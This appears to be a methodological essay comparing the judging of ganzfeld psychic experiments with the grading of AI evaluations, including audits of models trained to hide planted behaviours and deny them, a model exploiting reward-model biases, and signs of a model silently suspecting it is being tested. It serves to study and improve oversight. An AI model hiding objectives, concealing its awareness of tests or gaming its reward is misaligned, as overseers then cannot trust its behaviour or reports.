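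One ordinary explanation is wear on the videotape, since the system played a clip repeatedly each time it was the target. However, decoys that had been targets in earlier sessions would also be worn. Hyman did not claim to have identified the cause, and wrote that the pattern alone didn't prove a flaw.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Milton and Wiseman collected 30 studies that began in 1987 or later, when researchers could have read the communiqué's standards. The studies came from seven laboratories and had 1,198 sessions in total. The average effect size was 0.013, almost zero, and the combined p-value was 0.24. They thought this could be because either the automated studies had flaws that the new ones avoided, or the new ones had less favourable conditions for psychic perception.

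The result depends partly on how the studies are combined. Milton and Wiseman's method, which they chose in advance, gives a study of four sessions as much weight as one of 100. Jessica Utts later counted individual sessions instead and found 327 hits, or 27%, with a p-value of 0.036. Her method makes better use of large studies, but she chose it after the results were public.

The new studies' hit rate of 27% also doesn't differ clearly from the automated ganzfeld's 32%. With this many sessions, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The new studies failed to confirm the earlier success, but they don't show that it was spurious.

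*Updating the Ganzfeld Database* (Bem, Palmer and Broughton, 2001) added ten newer studies and reported a significant overall hit rate of 30%. Much of the increase came from one study by Dalton, which had 60 hits in 128 sessions. *Optimising methodological practices within psychology* (Pooley, 2024) describes Milton's similar 1999 update, in which the overall result was significant with Dalton's study (p = 0.011) but not without it (p = 0.074).

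Bem and colleagues thought the average had fallen because researchers had started to experiment with the procedure, for example by using music as the target. Three graduate students who didn't know the results rated how closely each study followed the standard method. The 29 studies that followed it more closely had a hit rate of 31%, compared with 24% for the nine that followed it least.

The people who wrote the raters' instructions knew the studies' results, although the raters did not. The idea of rating how standard each study was came from an online debate in which researchers had noticed that several unsuccessful studies used unusual methods. The instructions told the raters to count artistic participants as standard, which favoured Dalton's study of creative people. Even without that study, the standard studies have a hit rate of about 29.5%, which chance would rarely produce.

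However, a standard study isn't necessarily well protected against sensory leakage. Bem and colleagues told the raters to ignore changes that affected only the likelihood of leakage, so their comparison can't show how the safeguards affected the results.

Storm, Tressoldi and Di Risio, in *Meta-Analysis of Free-Response Studies, 1992–2008* (2010), came closer to testing that. They found a hit rate of 32% in 29 ganzfeld studies from 1997 to 2008, even after they excluded Dalton's as an outlier. Two graduate students, again blind to the results, scored the methods of these and other free-response studies against a list of safeguards, such as sound insulation and random placement of the target among the decoys. The quality scores had almost no correlation with the effect sizes (0.08).

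However, 58 of the 67 studies in the review met at least five of the seven quality criteria, so there were few badly protected studies to compare with the rest. The raters could also score only what was in the reports. About a fifth of the reports didn't include a statement that the target's position was random, though Storm and colleagues assume that it was.

| Studies | Number | Sessions | Hit rate |
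|---|---|---|---|
| Early ganzfeld, 1974–1981 | 28 | about 840 | 35% |
| Automated ganzfeld, 1983–1989 | 10 | 329 | 32% |
| Milton and Wiseman, 1987–1997 | 30 | 1,198 | 27% |
| Added by Bem and colleagues | 10 | 463 | 37% |
| Storm and colleagues, 1997–2008 | 29 | 1,498 | 32% |

The last two rows overlap, because Storm and colleagues included nine of the ten studies that Bem and colleagues had added.

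### The newest meta-analysis

In *Stage 2 Registered Report*, Tressoldi and Storm (2024) analysed 113 results from 1974 to 2020. They registered their analysis plan before they began, which limited their freedom to choose among methods, but not that of the researchers who ran the original studies. Tressoldi and Storm hope to follow up with a meta-analysis of preregistered studies alone.

Tressoldi and Storm's average effect size was about 0.08, equivalent to a hit rate of about 28.5% with four items. They also give a figure of 6.8 points above chance, or nearly 32%, but this is a simple average that counts a study with four sessions as much as one with 138. The median effect was only 0.017. They call the median uninformative because the studies differ so much, but it does suggest that a minority of successful studies raised the average.

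They found no sign that the effect had declined over the years. Storm and colleagues had earlier found a decline followed by a recovery, and Hyman dismissed a similar recovery in another analysis as a product of the type of curve used. The newer result is also compatible with a decline, because its confidence interval includes a fall of 0.002 a year, which over 40 years would total 0.08, the size of the average effect.

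The type of participant made more difference than the year. Participants selected for traits such as belief in psychic perception or experience of meditation had an average effect of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for everyone else. If the mix of participants changed at the same time as the judging, that change could hide the effect of better judging or be mistaken for it.

### Two readings of the SAIC experiments

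Remote viewing research went through a similar change. Hyman and Utts, who evaluated the ten SAIC experiments for the US government in 1995, agreed that the experiments avoided the flaws of the early SRI work, whose transcripts had contained many cues. They also agreed that the scores were too high and too consistent to be due to chance.

Utts concluded that "psychic functioning has been well established". She argued that critics could no longer attribute the results to methodological flaws, and that other laboratories had found effects of a similar size.

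Hyman admitted that he couldn't name a flaw that would explain the results, but he didn't think that was reason enough to accept them. Ganzfeld researchers had used their first protocol for about four years before anyone pointed out that the receiver might be able to tell which picture the sender had handled. The SAIC work had been secret, and its protocol was new and untried by any other laboratory. One judge, Edwin May, had also given all the verdicts.

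He also doubted that similar averages meant the laboratories had found the same thing. The automated ganzfeld succeeded with film clips but not with still pictures, while one SAIC experiment had the opposite result. Ganzfeld researchers got their best scores when participants judged their own sessions, while remote-viewing researchers got theirs when someone else did the judging.

Hyman recognised that his objection about undiscovered flaws applies to any experiment. The objection is still reasonable, because he listed the evidence that could answer it: new participants, new targets, several judges, and success in independent laboratories. Even then, he would accept only that there was an unexplained anomaly. The SAIC experiments show that a programme can remove the known cues and still score above chance, but they do not show what causes those scores.

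### Unpublished studies and flexible analysis

Strict judging can't prevent researchers from leaving a failed study unpublished. Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, used simulations to estimate how much this and similar practices could add to the hit rate. They took the sizes of 78 ganzfeld studies published since 1985, whose hit rate was 31%, and simulated the same number of sessions with no psychic effect. They left out earlier studies because they could not simulate faults such as sensory leakage.

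The first estimates assumed that every researcher used a given practice whenever possible. Under that assumption, publishing successful studies more readily than failures raised the hit rate by 3.5 percentage points. Abandoning a study after a poor start and leaving out its data raised it by 2.8 points, and excluding participants after seeing their results raised it by 1.2.

Bierman and colleagues then combined the practices at roughly the rates psychologists had reported in surveys. The simulated hit rate was still about 2.5 points below the real one. The simulations fitted the real data well if the true rate was 27%, which would mean that these practices explain about four of the six points above chance. They attribute the other two points to either a psychic effect or practices they hadn't identified. A remaining leak in the judging would also explain them.

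They could also fit the data well with no true effect, but only by assuming that 93% of researchers published selectively and 77% removed participants with poor results. A later simulation, *A study of heterogeneity in parapsychological databases*, likewise concluded that questionable practices don't adequately explain the ganzfeld results.

These estimates depend on how often parapsychologists use such practices, which nobody has measured well. The evidence on unpublished studies is contradictory:

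- A 1980 survey by Susan Blackmore found 19 unpublished ganzfeld studies. Seven of them (37%) were significant, not much less than the 43% in Honorton's analysis.
- A survey of all the studies completed at the University of Edinburgh's parapsychology unit found that researchers had reported 70% of the significant ones and 15% of the others.

In the newest meta-analysis, Tressoldi and Storm calculated that their effect would almost disappear if successful studies were at least four times as likely to be published as the rest, and they considered the result fairly robust. In the Edinburgh survey, successful studies were 4.7 times as likely to be reported. This shows that a bias of the necessary size is realistic, though not that the effect is spurious, because the survey covered one laboratory and wasn't limited to ganzfeld studies.

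### How much of the change came from better judging?

The hit rates don't clearly show how the safeguards affected the results. None of these reviews compares sessions randomly assigned to strict or loose judging. Laboratories improved their judging while also changing their targets, participants and reporting standards, and the differences of a few points in hit rate could be due to chance. If Bierman and colleagues are right, selective reporting and flexible analysis could account for more of the recent excess than any known fault in the judging. For the early studies, nobody can say how much of the excess came from leakage.

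Comparisons that use the same sessions are more informative. In Sondow's 1979 study, the hit rate was 25 points higher when participants judged their own sessions than when independent judges read the transcripts. The excess in dispute in the meta-analyses is ten points at most. An AI evaluator can make the same kind of comparison by grading one set of responses twice, with and without a safeguard.

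## Grading reports about hidden facts in audits, explanations and introspection tests

Some AI evaluations have almost the same structure as a ganzfeld trial. The experimenter knows a hidden fact about a model, such as a habit it learned in training or a word inserted into its internal activity. An auditor, or the model itself, describes the hidden fact in free text, and a judge decides whether the description fits. Because this is a matching task, the judge could pick the real fact from among decoys, but in most published tests it doesn't.

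In the table, activations are the numbers inside a model as it processes text, and a feature is a recurring pattern in them.

| Test | Does the judge see decoys? | Could a system get it right without the evidence? | Do researchers measure false alarms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a planted behaviour | No | Sometimes, by listing common AI faults | Not with unmodified models |
| Explaining what a feature responds to | Yes | Sometimes, from cues in the examples | Yes |
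| Describing a model's activations | Usually not | Often, from the text the model was reading | In some tests |
| Naming an inserted concept | No | Not from the prompt, but the insertion pushes the model to say the word | Yes |

### Finding a planted behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of people to find it. Three succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this exercise into a benchmark in which an AI agent does the auditing. Its 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, with four versions per behaviour. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Further training taught the models not to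 confess to these behaviours.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits up to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares them with a description of the true behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess captures it. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. Agents succeeded 35.5% of the time when they could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time when they could also have a helper model write up to 100 openings, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", for the audited model to continue.

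The judge is in the same position as a reader standing under the pedestrian overpass. The judge is told that vague observations are not sufficient, which should help. But without decoys, nobody knows how often at least one of ten guesses would fit a behaviour that the model doesn't have. If each guess has a 3% chance of fitting by luck, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten fits is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%.

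Some of the behaviours are also easy to guess. The agent knows that the researchers have planted something concerning, and flattery, self-promotion and deferring to users who are wrong are well-known faults of language models. The agent could list all three without asking the model any questions.

Guessing can't explain all of the results, though. On one type of model, agents that could only chat found the hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits, while agents with the helper model found it in 15. The favouritism toward Anthropic researchers would be very hard to guess, yet agents with a different tool found it in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A list of stock guesses would score the same with any tool, so comparisons between tools are more trustworthy than the success rates. These comparisons can still mislead, because a tool can change what an agent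 guesses. Agents that read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, often then tested for self-preservation, which the chat-only agents almost never raised.

Every audited model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show what agents would report if there were nothing to find. One tool, which altered models' activations to push them toward honesty, produced false leads because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. Agents with this tool succeeded only 22.3% of the time. An agent is not penalized for a wrong guess as long as another guess on its list is right.

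Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the hidden objective from 2025. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward model used to train it, such as a bias towards recipes with chocolate. They gave some agents a tool that describes the model's activations in ordinary language. These agents could identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

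The researchers chose an auditor with no knowledge of the 2025 paper, which removed one way to get the answer from general knowledge. Their grading is harder to assess. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and revised the rubric until the LLM judge's grades matched theirs. They also added a clause that gives credit for evidence from inside the model, because an earlier rubric had given too little credit for it. The change is reasonable, but it favours agents with the new tool. The comparison would be more convincing with results from both rubrics and a check of the judge on reports that the researchers hadn't used to revise the rubric.

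### Explaining what a feature responds to

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to split a model's activations into thousands of features. A language model then writes an explanation of each feature, such as "male pronouns", based on texts that activate it. To score the explanation, a judge reads it with several texts and decides which should activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method, called detection, and a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge decides whether marked words in each text fit the explanation.

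Unlike a ganzfeld judge, this judge compares one description with many targets and many decoys. False alarms lower the score, because a judge that accepts everything is wrong about every decoy. *DECODE* (2026) gives 0.5 as the resulting baseline for a judge that chooses at random.

The decoys in *DECODE* are random texts that don't activate the feature, so they can be too easy to rule out, as a violin is when the target is a waterfall. If a feature responds to river banks, "rivers" is too broad an explanation, but only a decoy that mentions a river and not its banks would reveal that.

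The way researchers prepare the texts can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public collection of features. The texts that activate a feature are 17 tokens (word-pieces) long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the ninth token. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the explanation, therefore gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the LLM judges.

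This is a cue-only test like the one with Hammid's transcripts, and it has some of the same limits. The stored runs don't record the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program had instead marked random tokens in the decoys, the rule would have scored 0.880, which is not clearly better than the judges. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and it doesn't depend on where the marks fall in the decoys.

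The cues were more than enough to produce the judges' scores, but there is little evidence that the judges relied on them. Each judge had only 16 examples in which the ninth-token cue pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges rarely followed it. However, they scored higher on features for which counting the marks also worked well.

Chen then removed the position cue by cutting natural text at random places. A judge predicted how active the feature would be on each token, and the score was the correlation between its predictions and the real activity. One recent judge, Jev, scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, averaged over 49 features. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. So the explanations contain information about their features, and the comparison with shuffled explanations shows this much more clearly than a high score on the original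 examples could.

### Descriptions of a model's activations

Other methods describe a model's activations at a particular moment. One model, the target, reads some text, and a second model, the verbalizer, receives the target's activations and answers questions about them. Researchers hope the answers will reveal something about the target that nobody could learn from the text alone.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving a model only the text and the question, for example a text that mentions the United States and a question about the country's currency. They compared this baseline with two verbalizers, LIT and Patchscopes.

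They also invented people and trained the target on their biographies, so that it learned facts the verbalizers hadn't. In the first of three versions, a person's name hinted at facts such as their country. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and in the third they made up the names and facts entirely. The last three columns of the table show how often each method named the right country.

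| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Real-world facts | Name hints at country | Shuffled | Entirely made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| Text only | 64% | 36% | 2% | 0% |

A model without the activations matches LIT's score of 64%. LIT's other score, 72%, beats the baseline, but LIT was also better at giving short answers, which the scoring favoured. When names no longer indicated the right country, LIT's accuracy fell almost to zero, although the target still had the information needed to answer.

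The failures don't prove that verbalizers never extract information from activations. The relevant fact may not have been present in the layers the researchers used, or the verbalizer may have been unable to produce a made-up name it had never seen. But success on the original questions is poor evidence that a verbalizer reveals information stored in the target model.

In another experiment, the verbalizer had learned facts about made-up people and the target hadn't. LIT still gave the "right" answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. That standard is too strict, because each question had at most ten possible answers and a verbalizer that had learned them could sometimes guess correctly. Patchscopes had even more chances to guess correctly, since it produces an answer for each layer of the verbalizer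 and is marked correct if any of them is right.

The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their auditors is a newer verbalizer. One model turns an activation into text, another turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards them when the result is close to the original. The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a passage on Korean history named a source that the passage didn't mention. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their basic tests, so they use these tests only to compare versions of the tool.

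They also used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the explanation of any token mentioned an evaluation. Even if only one explanation in 1,000 did so by mistake, this rule would flag about 5% of responses. The researchers therefore measured the false-alarm rate for whole responses by applying the same rule to ordinary use of Claude Code.

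It flagged 2 of those 50 transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. But with only 50 ordinary transcripts, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little.

Two further controls are more informative. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences could be due to chance. The rewriting kept the task the same, but the result doesn't establish that Opus suspected a test, because the verbalizer might have inferred one from traces of the prompt's wording. The researchers also strengthened or weakened the representation of being tested in Opus's activations, and the share of flagged responses rose or fell accordingly. The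 explanations therefore do respond to that representation, but this experiment doesn't show how often Opus forms it on its own.

### Naming an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can describe its own activations. He asked Claude models to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", recorded the activations, and subtracted the average for other words to get a list of numbers that represented the word. He then told the model that a researcher could insert "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. He added the numbers to the model's activations while it processed the question and wrote its answer.

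The experiment used 50 randomly chosen words. Claude Sonnet 4 counted a trial as a success if the answer was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, identified the concept, and made the claim before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Choosing the best settings after trying many can inflate a result, but a variant of the prompt gave a similar success rate of 18%.

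The judge has to know the word to decide whether the answer identifies it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes a judging prompt for this kind of test, which also allows "a closely related concept". When the word was "secrecy", Opus suggested "concealment, hiddenness, or privacy", which most readers would accept. Other matches will be less clear, and decoys would show how lenient the judge is.

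Lucky guesses are a smaller problem here than in the audits. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models. When Qwen3-235B reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. A model that always answered "apple" would be right for at most one of the 821 concepts. Qwen identified the right concept in up to 13.9% of coherent answers, depending on the layer.

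A better explanation for the correct names is that the insertion makes the model more likely to say the word, whether or not it has noticed anything. If the model answers yes for some other reason, it may still say the word next. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the insertion before the model began to answer, it identified the concept far less often. This direct effect on the answer is similar to sensory leakage, and decoys wouldn't reveal it, since the judge would still pick the right word.

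A model's claim to have detected something is therefore more interesting than the name it gives. Lindsey found that none of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an insertion, though some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many. He also checked whether an insertion makes a model say yes to everything by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the rate of yes answers didn't rise.

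Lederman and Mahowald asked questions that were closer to the original. At one setting, Qwen with an insertion said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an inserted thought more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald concluded that there was a real effect. Trials without an insertion had given no false alarms, so using them as the only control would not have shown that Qwen also made these other claims when it had an insertion.

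The false-alarm rate also depends on the prompt, so a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), when the prompt included a document favourable to the idea of introspection, Llama 3.3 70B claimed to detect an insertion in up to 97% of the trials that had none.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a different kind of decoy. In some trials they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had given promising results on the original test, often reported these trials as inserted thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an inserted thought.

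This suggests that the models detect something unusual without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which might do better. Researchers also disagree about what would count as introspection, and better judging can't settle that. Lederman and Mahowald think that noticing an anomaly without knowing its content is compatible with leading theories of human introspection, while Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own internal states as such.

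### A four-item version of AuditBench

AuditBench is the best candidate for decoys, because its main uncertainty is how often a list of guesses would fit the wrong behaviour. Its 14 behaviours can serve as decoys for one another, so researchers could use the existing models.

1. Draw four of the 14 behaviours at random, then draw one of the four as the target and pick one of the models trained to have it.
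2. Let the agent audit the model under the published instructions, in a new session and without seeing the list of behaviours.
3. Replace the names of the model and tools with random codes. Remove quotations from the audited model, because a judge might recognise the behaviour in a quotation even if the agent misunderstood it.
4. Give a new judge the agent's ten guesses and the four behaviours in random order, without saying which is real. The judge must pick the one that the guesses fit best.
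5. Repeat the judging with only the agent's first choice, which it must name before the audit ends.

The chance rate is 25%. The researchers could also apply steps 3 and 4 to reports from the original audits by drawing three decoys for each. The chance rate would stay the same because the benchmark audited every behaviour equally often. A significance test has to allow for the dependence between the 16 audits of each model.

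Suppose every successful audit clearly identified the target and every failed audit contained no useful information. Based on the published success rates, chat-only agents would then score 35.5% plus a quarter of the remaining 64.5%, or about 52%. Agents with the helper model would score about 69%.

| Result with all ten guesses | Effect on the published conclusions |
|---|---|
| About 52% for chat only and 69% with the helper | Strengthens them, because the guesses fit the target much better than the decoys |
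| Both clearly higher | Suggests that failed audits also contained useful information |
| Both near 25% | Seriously weakens them, because the guesses fit the decoys as well as the target |
| Both about 52% | Supports the audits in general, but not the claim that the helper improves them |

If agents scored lower when only their first choice counted, it would mean that they often had the right idea on their list but couldn't tell it was right. This would matter to a company that can investigate only one suspected fault.

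The results should also be broken down by how similar the decoys are to the real behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues describe agents that saw evidence of a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation and mistook it for sycophancy. If the decoys were hidden loyalty to Russia, cheating on programming tests and concern for animals, a judge might still pick the real behaviour. If flattery were among the decoys, the judge would probably choose it instead. Both results are useful, since the first shows that the agent noticed something relevant and the second that it didn't identify the behaviour precisely.

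Decoys don't measure false alarms, so the researchers should also have the agent audit the unmodified Llama model under the same instructions. For each report, they can draw one of the 14 behaviours at random and ask the original judge whether any guess captures it. If 5% of these reports pass, most of the published 35.5% is a response to the planted behaviours, but if 30% pass, most of it could come from stock guesses. Some of the passing guesses might be correct, because an ordinary model may flatter people too, so the researchers should check how often the unmodified model shows each behaviour.

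The four-item test is easier than a real audit, where nobody has a list of possible faults, so the original success rate is still worth reporting along with the hit and false-alarm rates.

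## Would the safeguards change reported AI results?

A four-item version of AuditBench could confirm or undermine its published success rates, but most headline results about AI come from quality tasks. No study cited here graded the same answers with and without the full set of safeguards. Several did have different judges grade the same answers. In those studies, changing the judge usually changed the scores and often changed the ranking of closely matched models. It seldom reversed a large difference between models unless one of the judges was poor.

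### Five evaluations and the safeguards they report

HealthBench and ResearchRubrics grade answers against criteria that experts wrote. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals to compare models' work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, with an expert's work on the same task. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had language models grade answers to exam questions.

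In the table, "not reported" means the researchers' description of their grading doesn't mention a safeguard, though they may have used it. "No" means they didn't use it. A dash means the sources cited here don't show whether they used it. The HealthBench column relies mainly on *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026).

| Safeguard | HealthBench | ResearchRubrics | GDPval | Arena | Exam study |
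|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden model identity | — | Yes, for the LLM judges | Yes, apart from style | Yes, until the vote | Yes |
| Judge independent of contestants | No | No, for two of three judges | Yes, for the experts | Yes (public voters) | No |
| Random or balanced order of answers | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not reported | — | Does not apply |
| Mismatched control | — | Not reported | Not reported | — | Not reported |
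| Stated baseline | — | Not reported | An expert's work | Other models | Blank and official answers |
| Human check | Yes | Yes | Experts do the grading | The public votes | No |
| Analysis fixed in advance | — | Not reported | Not reported | — | Not reported |

A paper can report safeguards in a few words, as *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) does for masked identities and balanced positions. That paper reuses *GDPval*'s tasks with an LLM judge. *GDPval* itself doesn't mention the order in which experts saw the deliverables.

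Hiding names also has limits, because the text itself can reveal which model wrote it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

A judge's independence matters most when the top scores are close. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's research agent came first with 67.7% and OpenAI's second with 66.4%, but the main results table doesn't list which judge gave those scores. Without that information, a 1.3-point lead is too small to trust, since Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points too high on medical conversations.

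An LLM judge's agreement with people can look better than it is when the score for guessing isn't reported. HealthBench and ResearchRubrics compare LLM verdicts with human ones using macro F1, which averages a judge's performance on criteria that people marked as met and on those they marked as unmet. HealthBench's grader scores 0.709, and the ResearchRubrics judges score 0.72 to 0.76 when they give no partial credit. A judge that guessed at random but marked criteria as met as often as people do would score about 0.50.

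GDPval's automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, and experts agree with each other 71% of the time. But this measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader does at most 16 points better than always calling a tie, and the experts do at most 21 points better.

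Arena has a problem that parapsychologists would recognise as selective reporting. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an earlier version of the site's rules, let developers test several variants of a model before release. If a developer tests five equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating will be about 6 points too high on average. Rating the released model only on new votes would remove this advantage. Under Arena's rules, as updated in April (Arena, 2026), a pre-release score is preliminary until the official public release.

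### When every score moves

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges score the same answers from ten models to the 80 two-part prompts in MT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average score of 7.64 out of 10, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 9.58. A score of 8.5 would be well above Claude's average but well below Gemini's.

The scoring rule can have a similar effect. When Sharma and colleagues stopped giving half credit for partly satisfied criteria, the three research agents each lost 6 to 8 points, but their ranking stayed the same. A uniform shift like this matters mainly for claims about the level of performance. Sharma and colleagues concluded that no agent exceeded 70%, and a judge only 2.5 points more lenient would have overturned that conclusion. The same judge would hardly have affected the 11-point gap between Google's agent and Perplexity's.

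Other tests show the same pattern. In *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for building websites, switching to either of two other judges changed the scores by an average of 5.2 or 2.1 points, but the leading model stayed first. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge with people rating interpretations of interviews. The judge broadly agreed with people about which models were better, but its scores differed substantially from theirs in size. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that some LLM judges graded essays more harshly than others, enough to matter for absolute scores, but correcting for this didn't reliably change which judges agreed best with people.

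Sometimes even the scores barely change from one judge to another. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) reports a test of two judges that used the same rubric on mathematical tasks. They matched human verdicts 85% and 86% of the time, and agreed with each other on 96% of cases.

### When the ranking moves

Researchers have often observed that LLM judges disagree with people about individual answers but still rank models in much the same order. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five judges assessed 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models, and the researchers compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from human votes. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated. Nine models form 36 pairs, so τ also gives the number of pairs that a judge orders differently from the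 voters.

| Judge | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the opposite order | Significant conclusions that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8 between the judges' rankings, but it was 0.67. Every judge saw the answers without names and in both orders, so those two safeguards weren't enough to give the judges the same ranking.

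Some of the differences are consistent with self-preference. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, rated Anthropic's models lower than voters did. GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models most of all. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. Voters can also prefer a worse answer, so the table doesn't prove that Haiku is a more accurate judge than Opus.

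How much the choice of judge affects a ranking also depends on the benchmark. When Ayyagari compared the rankings from different judges, τ ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, and from 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval. A length limit had cut off some of the Arena-Hard answers, which may have increased the disagreement. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests whether models can personalise their answers, the main ranking was fairly stable under new judges, but the ranking on answerable questions alone was less stable. A keyword check scored the unanswerable questions, so the choice of judge could not affect those scores.

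Some instability would remain even with a better judge. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard. A judge with no random variation would have left the same number unresolved, because the main problem was the limited number of prompts.

Changing the raters can also change the rankings. *Whose Gold?* (2026) replaced expert raters with crowd workers, which changed six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The models stayed in the same order, but when the researchers resampled the items, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. Rankings on larger leaderboards would change more easily because their models' scores are closer together.

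### When a conclusion fails

A ranking can change without affecting the conclusion that matters to a reader. Ayyagari therefore listed 15 expected results, such as one model beating another, based mainly on developers' model tiers, model generations and public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten runs with the main judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. Ten hold under a less strict standard that takes the majority of each judge's ten runs as its verdict. Every judge contradicted two of the expected results, one of them possibly because of the length of the answers.

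*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which reports on a single research project, checked four of its own conclusions with three judges. The judges often disagreed about individual labels, but the headline conclusion held with all three. Of the 12 combinations of judge and conclusion, nine supported the conclusion and the other three gave a tie.

Han and Kim's results are more worrying, because half of Luna's significant conclusions contradicted the voters'. A second judge from another developer can help catch such errors. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Luna and Haiku shared, seven of the eight matched the voters', but the other 15 of the 23 comparisons were left without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including one on which both differed from the voters. Comparing two judges can therefore help detect a bad one, but their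 agreement doesn't show that a result is correct.

### An exam where the judge hardly mattered

Lin's study is the strongest evidence that the choice of judge can make little difference. It used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from physics to Chinese. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, giving six sets of answers. Lin added a blank set and a set of official answers. Each of the six combinations of model and effort level then graded all eight sets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts.

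The answer accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores and the judge for 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from differences in how particular judges scored particular answers. More capable judges gave almost the same scores, and the two cheapest judges together were about as reliable as the full panel. The blank answers always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99%.

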